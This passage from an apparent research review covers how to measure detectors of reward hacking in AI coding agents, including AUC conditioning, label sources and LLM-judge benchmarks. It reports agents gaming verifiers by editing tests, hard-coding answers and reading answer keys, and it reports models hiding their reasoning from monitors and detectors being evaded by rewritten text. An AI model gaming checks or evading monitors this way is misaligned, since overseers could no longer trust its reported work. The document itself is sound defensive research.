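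High raw agreement can hide disagreement about rare exploits. Prasad and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to judge 1,258 runs, and the two agreed on 93.6 percent, with a kappa of 0.87. One task asked agents to predict labels that were coin flips, so no honest method could reliably do better than 50 percent. On that task, the judges agreed on 86.4 percent of runs, but Claude flagged 11.7 percent and GPT-5.4 flagged 21.0 percent. At those rates they would agree on about 72 percent by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.52. Prasad and colleagues attribute the difference between the judges to how large a gain each dismissed as noise.

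Two judges can also agree and both be wrong. Prasad and colleagues compared their two judges with human labels on a small sample that they had deliberately weighted toward difficult cases. When the judges agreed, the human agreed with them in 18 of 23 cases. Because of this weighting, the result does not estimate accuracy on ordinary runs.

Many disagreements concern the definition of an exploit, not what the agent did:

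- **Correcting a wrong test.** Zhong and colleagues count this as cheating because the instructions forbade it. Gabor and colleagues consider it possibly benign. When an independent annotator checked 305 attempts from *HACKTRACE* for Jiang and colleagues, five of the nine disagreements about whether an attempt used a shortcut concerned edits to the test file.
- **Matching an arbitrary format.** One program in *EvilGenie* calculated the right number and then used stored test values to decide how many decimal places to print. GPT-5 called this a hack, but the researchers did not, because the tests required an arbitrary format.
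- **Using forbidden answers without benefiting.** In the coin-flip task, agents often used the test labels to compare candidate models, although the instructions forbade this. Prasad and colleagues told their judges not to count it unless the submitted solution relied on the leak or did much worse on held-out data.

Reading the attempts more carefully cannot settle such cases. If a data set separately records what the agent did, whether this affected the reward and whether the result was correct, its users can apply their own definition of an exploited attempt.

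### The sources compared

| Source of labels | Cost | Exploits it misses | Honest work it mislabels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Low if the task has spare tests, higher if someone must write them | Copied correct answers, exploits in correct programs, and shortcuts that also fit the hidden tests | Slow programs, missed edge cases and features that do not work together |
| Leaky and strict evaluators | A second evaluator and a search rule for each known mechanism | Hard-coded answers, unknown mechanisms, and exploits in programs that pass the strict evaluator | Little, since an audit of 400 labeled hacks found no errors |
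| Planted loopholes | Building each loophole and its rule, after which labels are automatic | Any loophole that the designers did not plant | Files opened out of curiosity and bugs triggered by accident |
| Impossible tasks | Changing the tests and checking that no honest program can pass | None among passing attempts, but exploits specific to solvable tasks never appear | Honest passes on tasks that are still solvable, and arguably corrections of wrong tests |
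| Human or model annotation | Expert time for each attempt, or a model call for each attempt | Exploits with a plausible justification, or ones that depend on tests the reader cannot see | Unusual but legitimate code, such as adjustable parameters or special output formatting |

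## Measuring a detector on rewarded attempts only

Researchers can compute a detector's AUC from labeled attempts, but the result depends on which attempts they compare the exploits with. The reward already separates rewarded exploits from failures, so only the comparison with genuine successes tests the detector. An AUC over all attempts averages the two comparisons and can be high even if the detector cannot distinguish exploits from genuine successes at all.

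### How a pooled AUC splits in two

Suppose that only rewarded exploits count as positives, the attempts a detector should flag. Leaving aside honest errors that the verifier accepts, the negatives are genuine successes and honest failures. Let a be the fraction of negatives that are genuine successes. The AUC is the chance that a random exploit outscores a random negative, and that negative is a genuine success with probability a and a failure with probability 1 − a. Therefore

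pooled AUC = a × AUC(exploits against genuine successes) + (1 − a) × AUC(exploits against failures)

This holds exactly for any detector. The first AUC on the right is the *reward-conditioned AUC*.

Suppose 1,000 attempts include 40 rewarded exploits, 160 genuine successes and 800 honest failures. The fraction of non-exploits that are rewarded, a, is then 160 ÷ 960, or one sixth. A detector that outputs only the reward gives exploits and genuine successes the same score, for an AUC of 0.5 between those two groups. It scores every exploit above every failure, for an AUC of 1. Its pooled AUC is therefore 1/6 × 0.5 + 5/6 × 1, or 0.917, even though it adds no information to the verifier's reward.

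A detector can even have a respectable pooled AUC while doing worse than chance on rewarded attempts. If it ranked all genuine successes highest, then all exploits, then all failures, its pooled AUC would be 0.833 and its reward-conditioned AUC would be 0.

Because the AUC against failures cannot exceed 1, a pooled AUC does set a minimum:

reward-conditioned AUC ≥ (pooled AUC − (1 − a)) ÷ a

When a is one sixth, a pooled AUC of 0.95 guarantees an AUC of only 0.70 on rewarded attempts, and a pooled AUC of 0.90 guarantees only 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

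Pooled AUC also depends on the policy's solve rate. For the reward-only detector, it is 1 − a/2, where a is the fraction of negatives that are genuine successes. This is close to 1 when the policy solves almost nothing and 0.75 when a is one half. A detector's pooled AUC can therefore fall during training just because the policy is getting better at the task.

The minimum for the reward-conditioned AUC is more useful when most negatives earned the reward. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), Belenky, Itria and Johns trained a small detector on records of agents doing command-line tasks, taken from *Terminal Wrench* (2026). The AUCs reported in *Terminal Wrench* itself compare hacks only with successful ordinary runs, so they are already conditioned on reward. In the data Belenky and colleagues used, 3,516 of the 4,728 negatives had earned the reward. The share of negatives that earned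 the reward, a, is therefore 0.74, and using the reward alone as the detector would give an AUC of only 0.63. Their detector had a pooled AUC of 0.947. If the test set had the same mix as the full data, its reward-conditioned AUC was at least 0.93.

The detector's AUC also depends on whether the negatives include agents that were instructed to cheat but either solved the task legitimately or earned nothing. Leaving this group out raised the AUC to 0.965. The identity holds for any division of the negatives, and here it implies an AUC of 0.93 against the omitted group.

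Belenky and colleagues also left this group out when they tested GPT-5.4 as a judge. The judge's median suspicion score was 0.94 for these attempts and 0.05 for ordinary successes. They argue that including the group would penalize the judge for correctly noticing the instruction to cheat, which was still visible in the agents' reasoning. But about half of the group were genuine successes, and a detector of rewarded exploits raises a false alarm when it flags those. Such instructions are probably rare in ordinary training, so the omission may matter little there.

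### False alarms among genuine successes

A pooled false-alarm rate is also an average. A rate of 5 percent on the 960 negatives means 48 false alarms, but it does not show which negatives were flagged. Suppose the detector also has a recall of 80 percent, so it flags 32 of the 40 exploits.

| Where the 48 false alarms fall | Genuine successes flagged | Precision among rewarded attempts |
|---|---|---|
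| All on genuine successes | 30% | 40% |
| In proportion to the size of each group | 5% | 80% |
| All on failures | 0% | 100% |

A detector that has partly learned to recognize success will have results close to those in the first row, because it gives rewarded attempts higher scores whether or not they are exploits. If a flag only cancels the reward, a false alarm on a failure has no effect because there is no reward to cancel, but a false alarm on a genuine success takes reward away from behavior that training is supposed to reinforce.

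### Counting failed exploits as positives

Some studies also want the detector to flag exploits that earned nothing. Let b be the fraction of exploits that earned the reward. The pooled AUC is then an average of four comparisons:

| Comparison | Weight | AUC of the reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded exploits against genuine successes | b × a | 0.5 |
| Rewarded exploits against honest failures | b × (1 − a) | 1 |
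| Failed exploits against genuine successes | (1 − b) × a | 0 |
| Failed exploits against honest failures | (1 − b) × (1 − a) | 0.5 |

For the reward-only detector, the sum simplifies to 0.5 + (b − a)/2. The detector scores above chance if exploits earn the reward more often than other attempts, and below chance if less often. If 60 of the 800 failures in the example were failed exploits, b would be 0.4 and a would be 0.18, and the reward-only AUC would drop from 0.917 to 0.61.

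Jiang and colleagues built two coding environments and labeled shortcuts in both, whether or not they worked. They then computed the AUC for detecting shortcuts from the visible test result alone, averaged over problems. In the environment where the model could not edit the tests, most shortcuts passed and most other attempts failed, and the AUC was 0.742. In the environment where it could edit them, most shortcuts failed, and the AUC was 0.427. Among passing attempts only, the AUC was 0.5 in both environments because all of these attempts had the same test result.

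### Comparing attempts at the same task

A reward-conditioned AUC can still be misleading if some tasks are easier to exploit than others. Suppose the 200 rewarded attempts come from two tasks. On the first, which has an obvious loophole, 36 are exploits and 4 are genuine. On the second, 4 are exploits and 156 are genuine. A detector that gives every attempt at the first task the same high score and every attempt at the second the same low score has a reward-conditioned AUC of 0.94. Its scores reflect only which task is easier to exploit, so they don't distinguish exploits from genuine successes within either task.

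Real tasks can differ this much, as the leaky problems and the others did in Zhang's experiment. Comparing only attempts at the same task avoids this problem. To calculate this *within-problem AUC*, Jiang and colleagues compute an AUC for each problem that has both positives and negatives, then average them with equal weight. The task-recognizing detector above would score 0.5. Belenky and colleagues similarly checked a version of their detector that was not given the agents' reasoning. Its AUC was 0.72 both overall and within tasks, so it had not simply learned which tasks were exploitable.

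Conditioning on reward alone often doesn't reduce the usable sample much, but conditioning on the task as well can reduce it greatly. In the example, dropping the 800 failures hardly affects the uncertainty, which comes mostly from having only 40 exploits. For a detector with an AUC of 0.8, a standard approximation gives a standard error of about 0.04 with or without the failures. But if the 1,000 attempts were eight attempts at each of 125 tasks, the average task would have fewer than two rewarded attempts, and many tasks would have no pair to compare.

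Jiang and colleagues had 315 test problems, 239 of which had both shortcuts and other attempts. When they compared only passing attempts, the number of such problems fell from 84 to 51 where the tests were read-only, and from 155 to 17 where the model could edit them. On those 17 problems, the 95 percent interval for one of their detectors was 0.17 wide, compared with about 0.01 before the restriction.

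A within-problem AUC also omits every task on which all the rewarded attempts are exploits. These tasks are especially important in training because GRPO reinforces only exploits on them. A study can cover them by reporting the detector's recall on these tasks at the same threshold it uses for other tasks.

### The same problem in medical testing

Medical statisticians faced a similar problem with tests such as prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker for prostate cancer. Both PSA levels and the risk of cancer rise with age. If a study compares older men who have cancer with younger men who don't, some of the test's apparent accuracy comes from age, which the doctor already knows. The reward and the task can inflate a reward hacking detector's apparent accuracy in the same way.

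In *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy*, Janes and Pepe proposed a covariate-adjusted ROC curve and used it to measure the age-adjusted accuracy of PSA as a test for prostate cancer. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. Their method makes a separate curve for each value of the covariate, here age, and averages the curves, weighting each by the proportion of people with the disease who have that value, as *ROCnReg* (2020) explains.

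Now let the covariate be the reward. If only rewarded exploits count as positives, all the weight goes to the rewarded group, and the adjusted AUC is exactly the reward-conditioned AUC. If failed exploits count too, it becomes

b × AUC(rewarded exploits against genuine successes) + (1 − b) × AUC(failed exploits against honest failures)

The reward-only detector scores 0.5 on this measure for any values of a and b. If the covariate is the task, the method weights each task by its share of the exploits. Jiang and colleagues instead weight all tasks equally, so a task with one exploit counts as much as a task with fifty.

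Pooling can also make a detector look worse than it is. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (2018) shows that if the covariate is not associated with the disease, the pooled curve lies below the adjusted one, provided the separate curves are concave. If the covariate is associated with the disease, the pooled curve includes some of the covariate's own accuracy and can lie above or below the adjusted one. A detector that gives higher scores to long tasks, for example, may rank attempts well within each task but poorly across tasks.

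An adjusted curve assumes that the user can set a separate threshold for each value of the covariate. Suppose exploits score 0.9 and genuine successes score 0.7 on one problem, while exploits score 0.5 and genuine successes score 0.1 on another. The within-problem AUC is 1, but a single threshold of 0.6 would flag every genuine success on the first problem and miss every exploit on the second. If a training run applies one threshold to all problems, evaluating the detector therefore also requires error rates at that threshold.

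*Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests* (2020) recommends reporting the separate curves as the main result when accuracy varies with the covariate, and the adjusted curve when it does not. For detectors, this means reporting accuracy separately for rewarded and failed attempts if it differs between them.

Medical tests can also perform differently in different groups of patients. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that a test developed where a disease is common typically has lower sensitivity (recall) and fewer false alarms where the disease is rarer. Researchers often test reward hacking detectors on data that is about half exploits, so the error rates may not carry over to training runs with far fewer exploits, though detectors may not follow the same pattern as medical tests.

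*A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) uses data on 1,781 women to separate harmless differences of this kind from harmful ones. Harmful differences change the likelihood ratio (recall divided by the false-alarm rate), and so change how much can be inferred about the patient from a positive result.

This bias appears in the worked example when all the false alarms fall on genuine successes. The pooled likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.05, or 16. Among rewarded attempts, the odds of an exploit before any flag are 40 to 160, or 1 to 4. Multiplying these odds by 16 gives 4 to 1, which suggests a precision of 80 percent. But the likelihood ratio among rewarded attempts is only 0.80 ÷ 0.30, or about 2.7, so the true precision is 40 percent.

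How a study samples its negatives can also distort the AUC. *Evaluating and comparing biomarkers* shows that ignoring uneven sampling can severely bias an AUC, and corrects the bias by weighting each case by the inverse of its chance of selection. If a benchmark took equal numbers of successes and failures from the example, the reward-only detector would score 0.75 instead of 0.917. Weighting would recover the correct pooled AUC of 0.917, but readers would still learn little from it about rewarded attempts.

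### The right denominator for exploit rates

Estimates of how often models cheat also depend on whether they include all attempts or only rewarded ones. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and colleagues divide the number of exploits by the number of attempts that pass the visible tests. They argue that an attempt that fails these tests has neither solved the task nor exploited the reward, so it gives no evidence about reward hacking. If the rate included failures, a model that failed every test would have a hacking rate of zero, even though its attempts gave no evidence that it avoids hacking.

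They used this measure to test whether hacking learned on their arithmetic puzzles, where models could edit the problem and test files, carries over to ordinary programming. Of the eight models they trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned the others on o4-mini's passing solutions, a few of which were hacks, and applied the same reinforcement learning. Two of these models reached hacking rates of 80 to 90 percent during training, but Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. Removing the hacks from the fine-tuning data kept hacking near zero for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two that had hacked.

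On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems not used in training, the share of passing programs that were exploits rose from 4 to 41 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3 to 38 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 3 percent after fine-tuning and 17 percent after reinforcement learning. The models cheated on HumanEval by hard-coding the visible answers, whereas in the puzzles the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B had almost always replaced the test function. A language model made these judgments, and its agreement with human labels had a kappa between 0.63 and 0.78.

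On harder LeetCode problems, the final rates were only 10 to 14 percent. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that difficulty makes exploits harder to carry out. But genuine solutions also become rarer on hard problems, so the share of passing programs that are exploits falls only if exploits become rarer faster than genuine solutions do. In other studies, exploits made up a larger share of successes on harder tasks.

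The share of rewarded attempts that are exploits still depends partly on the policy's ability, as well as on its tendency to hack. In the example of 1,000 attempts, 40 of the 200 rewarded attempts are exploits, or 20 percent. If the policy learned to solve 300 of the tasks it had failed and cheated as often as before, that rate would fall to 8 percent, while the rate per attempt would stay at 4 percent. The rate per rewarded attempt is the right one for judging how far to trust a reward, and the rate per attempt shows whether cheating has become more common.

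### Averaging over sources does not condition on reward

A related pooling problem arises when a benchmark combines data from several sources. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines parts of eleven public data sets into a benchmark of 92,761 rows. It tests six language models as judges on 5,021 responses from six of the sources. Each judge read the task and the response and estimated the probability of reward hacking.

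Quan and colleagues note that a judge can raise its pooled AUC by separating easy exploits in one source from easy negatives in another, so they also report the average of the AUCs for the individual sources. The last two columns of the table compare two sources of long sessions with tool use, METR's MALT and the TRACE benchmark, with the other four sources.

| Judge | Pooled AUC | Average per source | MALT and TRACE | Other four sources |
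|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 0.943 | 0.878 | 0.978 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 0.951 | 0.902 | 0.978 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (without MALT) | 0.960 | 0.938 | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 0.933 | 0.847 | 0.958 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 0.891 | 0.791 | 0.913 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 0.857 | 0.871 | 0.805 |

Pooling the sources raised some scores and lowered others, as expected from the medical literature. Qwen has the highest pooled AUC, but Gemini has the highest AUC when averaged by source. GPT-5 Nano's AUC is 0.04 higher when averaged by source than when pooled.

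On the sessions with tool use, the four strongest judges tested on all six sources had accuracy 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower than on the other data, and recall 25 to 28 points lower. GPT-5 Nano's accuracy was higher on these sessions. The sessions also differ from the other data in length, type of task, kind of cheating and how the labels were made, so the comparison cannot show that tool use caused the drop. It does suggest that the high pooled scores overstate how well such judges would monitor coding agents.

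Detectors can also learn to recognize a source. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on five of six sources and tested it on the sixth, holding out each in turn. Fine-tuning raised the average AUC from 0.859 to 0.895, but on one source, School of Reward Hacks, it lowered the AUC from 0.869 to 0.729. When they trained the model on all six sources and tested it on new prompts from those sources, the AUC was 0.997. This last figure is pooled rather than averaged, so it is not strictly comparable with 0.895, but the gap suggests that much of what the model learned applied only to familiar sources.

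Averaging by source still does not separate rewarded attempts from failures. If most exploits within a source earned the reward and most clean examples did not, a judge could score well by recognizing success. The clean examples in School of Reward Hacks are usually good-faith answers to the same prompts as the hacks, while those in MALT are runs that reviewers labeled normal, which may include failures. The metadata in *RH-Detect* includes how the labels were checked and which model wrote the response, but not whether the attempt earned a reward, so nobody can compute a reward-conditioned AUC for the whole benchmark.

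One part of the benchmark, the *Terminal Wrench* data, does let us measure a detector on rewarded attempts only. Quan and colleagues added this data later and excluded attempts that earned no reward, so its exploits and clean examples were all rewarded. Their reported results do not include it.

### What a study should report

A few extra figures would let readers judge a detector's performance on rewarded attempts:

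- the number of rewarded exploits, failed exploits, genuine successes, honest failures and honest accepted errors, and how the researchers sampled each group
- the AUC of the reward alone, as a baseline
- the AUC for rewarded exploits against genuine successes, with a confidence interval, and separately the AUC against failures
- the same reward-conditioned AUC within tasks, with the number of tasks that contributed and the weight of each
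- recall and the false-alarm rate among genuine successes at a threshold chosen in advance, and the resulting precision at the hacked share expected in use
- exactly what the detector read

Whether the responses include written reasoning can change the result as much as the choice of judge. When Quan and colleagues removed the reasoning, the AUC rose from 0.779 to 0.849 for Qwen3.5-4B but fell from 0.977 to 0.950 for Qwen 3.5 Flash, which was tested on a smaller set of examples.

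## Detectors that read code, actions and written reasoning

The text of an attempt can include the code the model submits, a log of its actions, and the reasoning it writes along the way. A detector that reads only this text needs no access to the model's internal states. Most such detectors are LLM judges.

### One judge reading one attempt

Wong and colleagues published the full prompt for the judge in their LeetCode environment. It contains a general description of reward hacking, an account of how the environment tests programs, a list of ways to manipulate an evaluation, a scoring scale, the LeetCode problem and the model's response. It does not mention the loophole, so the judge has to work out that replacing the test function is an exploit. The prompt also instructs the judge to score what the response does, regardless of how its comments and explanations describe it. The judge returns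 a whole number from 0, for a straightforward attempt, to 10, for a response aimed entirely at making the evaluation report success.

Four judges were tested on 1,577 responses, about 37 percent of which were exploits. Each judge had its own threshold, which was meant to keep false alarms at or below 5 percent.

| Judge | AUC | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.91 | 87% | 4.7% |
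| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.88 | 84% | 11.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.84 | 67% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.82 | 67% | 3.5% |

DeepSeek missed the target because it gave the maximum score to 11 percent of the non-exploits, so no threshold could lower its false-alarm rate below that.

The negatives were all non-exploit responses, including failed programs, so these are pooled AUCs. Pooling may matter less here than for a detector that sees test results, because an honest attempt that fails can look much like one that passes until someone runs the code. But this can't be confirmed from the published figures.

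A model that reasons in writing may state a plan that its code only implies. Baker and colleagues (2025) did influential early work on using a language model to monitor this reasoning for reward hacking. According to Wong and colleagues' summary of that work, penalizing what such a monitor catches can fail to stop the hacking and lead the model to disguise its reasoning. Detection results based on written reasoning may therefore not hold for a model trained with such a penalty.

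When an agent works in many steps, its final program may not contain evidence of reward hacking. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad and colleagues gave their judges a record of the files each agent read and wrote and its calls to the evaluator, along with its final program, written report and recomputed scores. The judges first decided whether the improvement in score came from reward hacking or real progress, then named the type of hack. The recomputed scores included results on held-out data, which the judges could not have learned from reading the attempt alone.

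Giving a monitor more evidence does not always help. In Kezendirane's experiments, an agent had to match orders with delivery records, and its visible score was the fraction of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without evidence. Kezendirane gave the monitors the full log, then added a summary of how each action had changed the list. With the summary, a small Llama monitor caught 13 of 14 exploit attempts, up from 10, but it also flagged 20 of 35 honest failures, up from 10. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught 11 attempts without the summary and 9 with it. A simple program with one rule for each kind of cheating caught all 14 and flagged one honest failure.

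Fixed rules cover only known exploits, so Kezendirane also scripted one that no rule or prompt named. The agent added orders from outside the task to its list and completed them, which raised the completed fraction. Gemini usually described this correctly but flagged none of the 30 examples, even when the prompt defined manipulation as anything that raises the score without real progress. The small Llama monitor flagged all 25 examples in the second set and none of 25 honest look-alikes, but its explanations described actions that never happened. A judge's score alone therefore doesn't show whether it correctly identified what the agent did. Reading the explanations would have exposed both problems.

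Long sessions with tool use also seem harder for judges, since Quan and colleagues measured lower accuracy on such data. Kezendirane cites a finding that frontier monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity.

### Rewarded exploits against legitimate successes

The main test in *Terminal Wrench* compares rewarded exploits only with legitimate successes, so the judge cannot use the reward to tell them apart. The researchers started with 1,860 command-line tasks from five public benchmarks and told agents to look for ways to pass the verifier without solving the task as intended. After more than 40,000 trials and a second, more thorough round of attacks, they had confirmed loopholes in 331 tasks.

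The data set contains 3,632 exploits by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In the most common type, with 2,243 attempts, the submission passes the tests but contains no real logic. Other attempts forge the expected output, read the answer key or replace system programs. The negatives are 2,352 successful attempts by the same models, made without the instruction to cheat.

GPT-5.4 was the judge. It read each attempt and gave it a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The researchers tested it on three versions of the exploits.

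| What the judge could read in the exploits | AUC | Recall at 5% false alarms | Average score of exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the instruction to cheat | 0.968 | 82% | 0.96 |
| The instruction removed and references to hacking rewritten | 0.947 | 62% | 0.91 |
| Commands and their results only, with the agent's text blanked | 0.917 | 44% | 0.82 |

The AUC falls by only 0.05 from the first row to the last, but recall falls by almost half. If one rewarded attempt in 20 were an exploit, precision at these thresholds would be 46 percent in the first row and 32 percent in the last.

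The researchers edited only the exploits and left the legitimate successes intact, so the successes' average score is 0.178 in every condition. The last row therefore compares exploits without reasoning to successes with reasoning, and does not show how well the judge would do if no attempt contained reasoning. Blanking the reasoning in the successes too would remove innocent explanations that may have lowered their scores, but the judge could also no longer use missing text to distinguish the exploits.

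The results also varied by agent. With the agent's text blanked, the AUC was 0.95 for exploits by GPT-5.4, 0.93 for Claude's and 0.88 for Gemini's.

### Did the judge detect the exploit or the instruction?

All the exploits in this test came from agents that were told to cheat, and none of the successes did. A detector can therefore score well by recognizing the instruction or its effects on the agent's behavior.

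The instruction is easy to recognize when it is visible. Belenky and colleagues report that a simple classifier based on which words appear in an attempt's first two actions reached an AUC of about 0.97, as high as the judge's. Rewriting the text did not remove every trace. They searched the rewritten exploits for remarks that revealed an assigned adversarial role, such as "authorized Red Team QA Agent", and flagged 34 percent of them. They deliberately set the search to flag too many, so the true share may be lower.

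Even perfect rewriting would not change the agent's behavior. An agent told to find a way around the verifier may start by reading the verifier's code, whether or not it goes on to cheat. In ordinary training, exploits arise without such an instruction and may look different. Kezendirane cites work showing that monitors trained on prompted hacks often fail to recognize hacks that arise during reinforcement learning.

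After Belenky and colleagues cleaned the data set, it contained 1,164 attempts in which an agent was told to cheat but solved the task legitimately and earned the reward. They describe these agents as refusing, although some may have looked for an exploit and not found one. These attempts allow a better-controlled comparison with the exploits, because in both groups the agent was told to cheat and earned the reward.

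The closest existing evidence comes from agents that were told to cheat but did not. The judge gave their attempts, which included both successes and failures, a median suspicion score of 0.94. The rewritten exploits in *Terminal Wrench* averaged 0.91, so the judge may barely separate the two groups. However, nobody had rewritten the non-cheating attempts, so they may have contained more references to cheating than the exploits did.

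A fair test would edit both groups in the same way. It would also compare attempts by the same agent, because the agents responded very differently to the instruction to cheat. According to *Terminal Wrench*, Claude produced 1,027 of the 1,216 legitimate solutions by agents told to cheat. Gemini produced only 38 of them, but 41 percent of the exploits. If the test didn't compare attempts by the same agent, a detector could do well by recognizing Claude's writing style.

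### A small trained detector

A judge like GPT-5.4 is expensive to run on every attempt in a large training run. Belenky and colleagues trained their small detector, a transformer with 14 million parameters, on one laptop in 15 hours. They estimate that it costs roughly one ten-thousandth as much per attempt as the judge.

The detector's *encoder* converts the task, the agent's reasoning, its commands and their results into 128 numbers, which represent a point on a sphere. A logistic regression then turns these numbers into a probability that the attempt is an exploit. Belenky and colleagues call the regression a linear probe, but its input is the encoder's output, not the agent's internal states.

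The encoder learns from pairs of attempts. Each attempt has three yes-or-no labels: whether it earned the reward, whether it was an exploit and whether the agent was told to cheat. The target distance between two encoded attempts is proportional to the number of labels on which they differ, with 2/3 for one difference and 4/3 for two. The training loss is the squared difference between the actual and target distances.

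An exploit differs from an ordinary success on two labels, because the agent behind the exploit was also told to cheat, but it differs on only one from a legitimate success by an agent given the same instruction. The training is therefore designed to place exploits twice as far from ordinary successes as from these legitimate successes, which would make the better comparison.

No task appeared in both the training and test data. The detector's pooled AUC of 0.947 equals the judge's AUC on the rewritten exploits in *Terminal Wrench*, but the two AUCs use different negative examples. To compare the detector and the judge on the same attempts, Belenky and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with the published judge prompt on 442 of the 690 test attempts (223 rewritten exploits and 219 ordinary successes).

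| Detector | AUC | Recall at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder with logistic regression | 0.965 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge | 0.951 | 71% |

The AUCs differ by little more than their sampling errors, which are about 0.01 each. The gap in recall is larger, but 5 percent of 219 successes is only 11 attempts, so each threshold depends on a few unusual cases. The encoder also had the advantage of training on 5,689 attempts from the same data set, while the judge saw no examples.

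Belenky and colleagues also cite an AUC of 0.972 as the best result for a single judge in *Terminal Wrench*, but that figure is for exploits committed by GPT-5.4, which was the only judge in that study.

The small detector depends heavily on the agent's written reasoning. When Belenky and colleagues removed that text from the test attempts, the AUC fell from 0.947 to 0.621 and recall fell from 83 to 9 percent. Part of this drop occurred because the encoder had never seen attempts without the text. A new encoder trained without it reached an AUC of 0.763 and a recall of 23 percent. Commands and their results therefore contain some evidence of cheating, but this encoder could use little of it.

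Combining the two encoders would not help much. On a sample with 167 exploits, the encoder that reads written reasoning caught 143. The encoder without reasoning caught 74, but the first had missed only 7 of those, and adding the second would also add 43 false alarms.

Belenky and colleagues deleted actions one at a time to find out which ones influenced the score. In exploits, about 54 percent of the total influence came from the first fifth of the attempt, when agents typically inspected the verifier and the tests. This is useful as an early warning, but an agent can inspect the verifier without exploiting it.

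The detector was also easy to mislead. When a language model rewrote the reasoning in 30 detected exploits in neutral technical language, leaving the commands unchanged, 7 escaped detection. In an artificial sequence built to look innocent, changing a single token raised the estimated probability of an exploit from 0.3% to 88%.

Even simpler text-based detectors exist, such as the logistic regression on features of a program's syntax that Jiang and colleagues used as a baseline.

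### Comparing several attempts

GRPO already produces a group of attempts at each task, so a judge could read them side by side. An exploit may be easier to recognize next to an ordinary solution. Deshpande and colleagues tested this idea with their TRACE benchmark. Its 517 simulated coding sessions average 26 messages and cover 54 categories of hack. The negatives are the 249 clean sessions, many designed to look suspicious. The sessions have no rewards, so the test does not specifically compare exploits with rewarded successes.

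In the *isolated* setting, the judge reads one session and decides whether it contains a hack and, if so, what kind. In the *contrastive* setting, it reads a group of five or ten sessions and has to find the hacks. GPT-5.2, the best judge, scored 45 percent in the isolated setting and 63 percent in the contrastive one.

This score, which Deshpande and colleagues call the detection rate, is a macro F1 score rather than the share of hacks that the judge caught. It is the average of the F1 scores for hacked and clean sessions, each of which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for that class. With the benchmark's mix of sessions, a coin toss would score about 50 percent, and a judge that raised no false alarms but caught only one hack in eight would score about 45 percent.

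A low score can therefore mean that the judge is too reluctant to flag anything, even if it can tell hacked sessions from clean ones. Claude Opus 4.5 fits this pattern. When it saw one session at a time, it raised no false alarms but missed most hacks. When it saw sessions in groups of ten, its score rose by 34 percentage points, the largest gain of any judge. The cheaper judges that Quan and colleagues tested also ranked sessions from TRACE and a similar source fairly well when they saw them one at a time, with AUCs up to 0.90. Seeing several sessions together may thus have improved the judges' ability to recognize hacks, or only made them more willing to flag sessions. Comparing AUCs for single sessions and groups would help distinguish these explanations.

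Deshpande and colleagues also found that judges identified the type of hack better as the share of clean sessions in a group rose from 25 to 90 percent. This is a problem for training on hard tasks, where most or all rewarded attempts may be exploits and the judge has few or no genuine successes to compare them with. The benchmark's sessions also come from more than 37 engineering fields and are not repeated attempts at one task, so its results may not apply to real GRPO groups.

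Judges did best on hacks visible in the code, such as changed tests, and much worse on hacks that could be detected only by understanding the purpose of the work, such as using leaked information. Deshpande and colleagues also found that judges often took the simulated user's acceptance of a result as proof that nothing was wrong, and that they were more lenient when the agent openly admitted a shortcut.

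A vote among judges might not correct such errors. The three best judges agreed with one another on 90.9 percent of decisions, with a kappa of 0.81, so they probably make many of the same mistakes.

### Finding when an exploit began

Some exploits are hard to recognize in a single attempt or group because they develop gradually. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built an agent that searches the log of a whole training run for the step where an exploit began. They tested it on instruction-following and health questions, with a language model scoring each response against a list of criteria.

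To have a known answer to check against, the researchers planted a flaw in the reward. A second model added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had a particular feature, such as praise for itself, a blessing or a specific word. They trained Qwen3-4B in eight such settings, and it learned to exploit the bonus in six. They dated the start of each exploit to the first training step at which two measures passed set thresholds: the gap between the scores with and without the bonus, and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature. Because the date depends on the thresholds, they tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common date.

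The detection agent sees the step number, task, scoring criteria, response and total score for each attempt, but not the bonus. It first compares responses from early and late in training and proposes a shortcut that might explain the difference. It then writes code to measure how often the shortcut appears, narrows down the step at which it became common and checks high-scoring examples. If the evidence doesn't support any proposed shortcut, the agent raises no alarm. Otherwise it reports a starting step and the evidence for it.

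The best version missed the reference step by an average of 20 steps over the six runs. Most of that error came from one run, in which the exploit spread so slowly that the reference step ranged from 301 to 443. Claude Code, a general coding agent, missed by 33 to 70 steps on average, depending on the model behind it. Monitors that judged each step separately found no exploit in three of the six runs, and showing them the score did not help.

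Wang and colleagues also found that the model discovered a shortcut sooner if the shortcut's feature appeared more often in good responses than in bad ones early in training. Blessings in answers to health questions, which were about equally common in both, took over by step 68. Self-praise, which was more common in bad responses, didn't take over until step 460 or later. The shortcuts that spread first may therefore be harder to tell from real improvement, because good responses contain them too.

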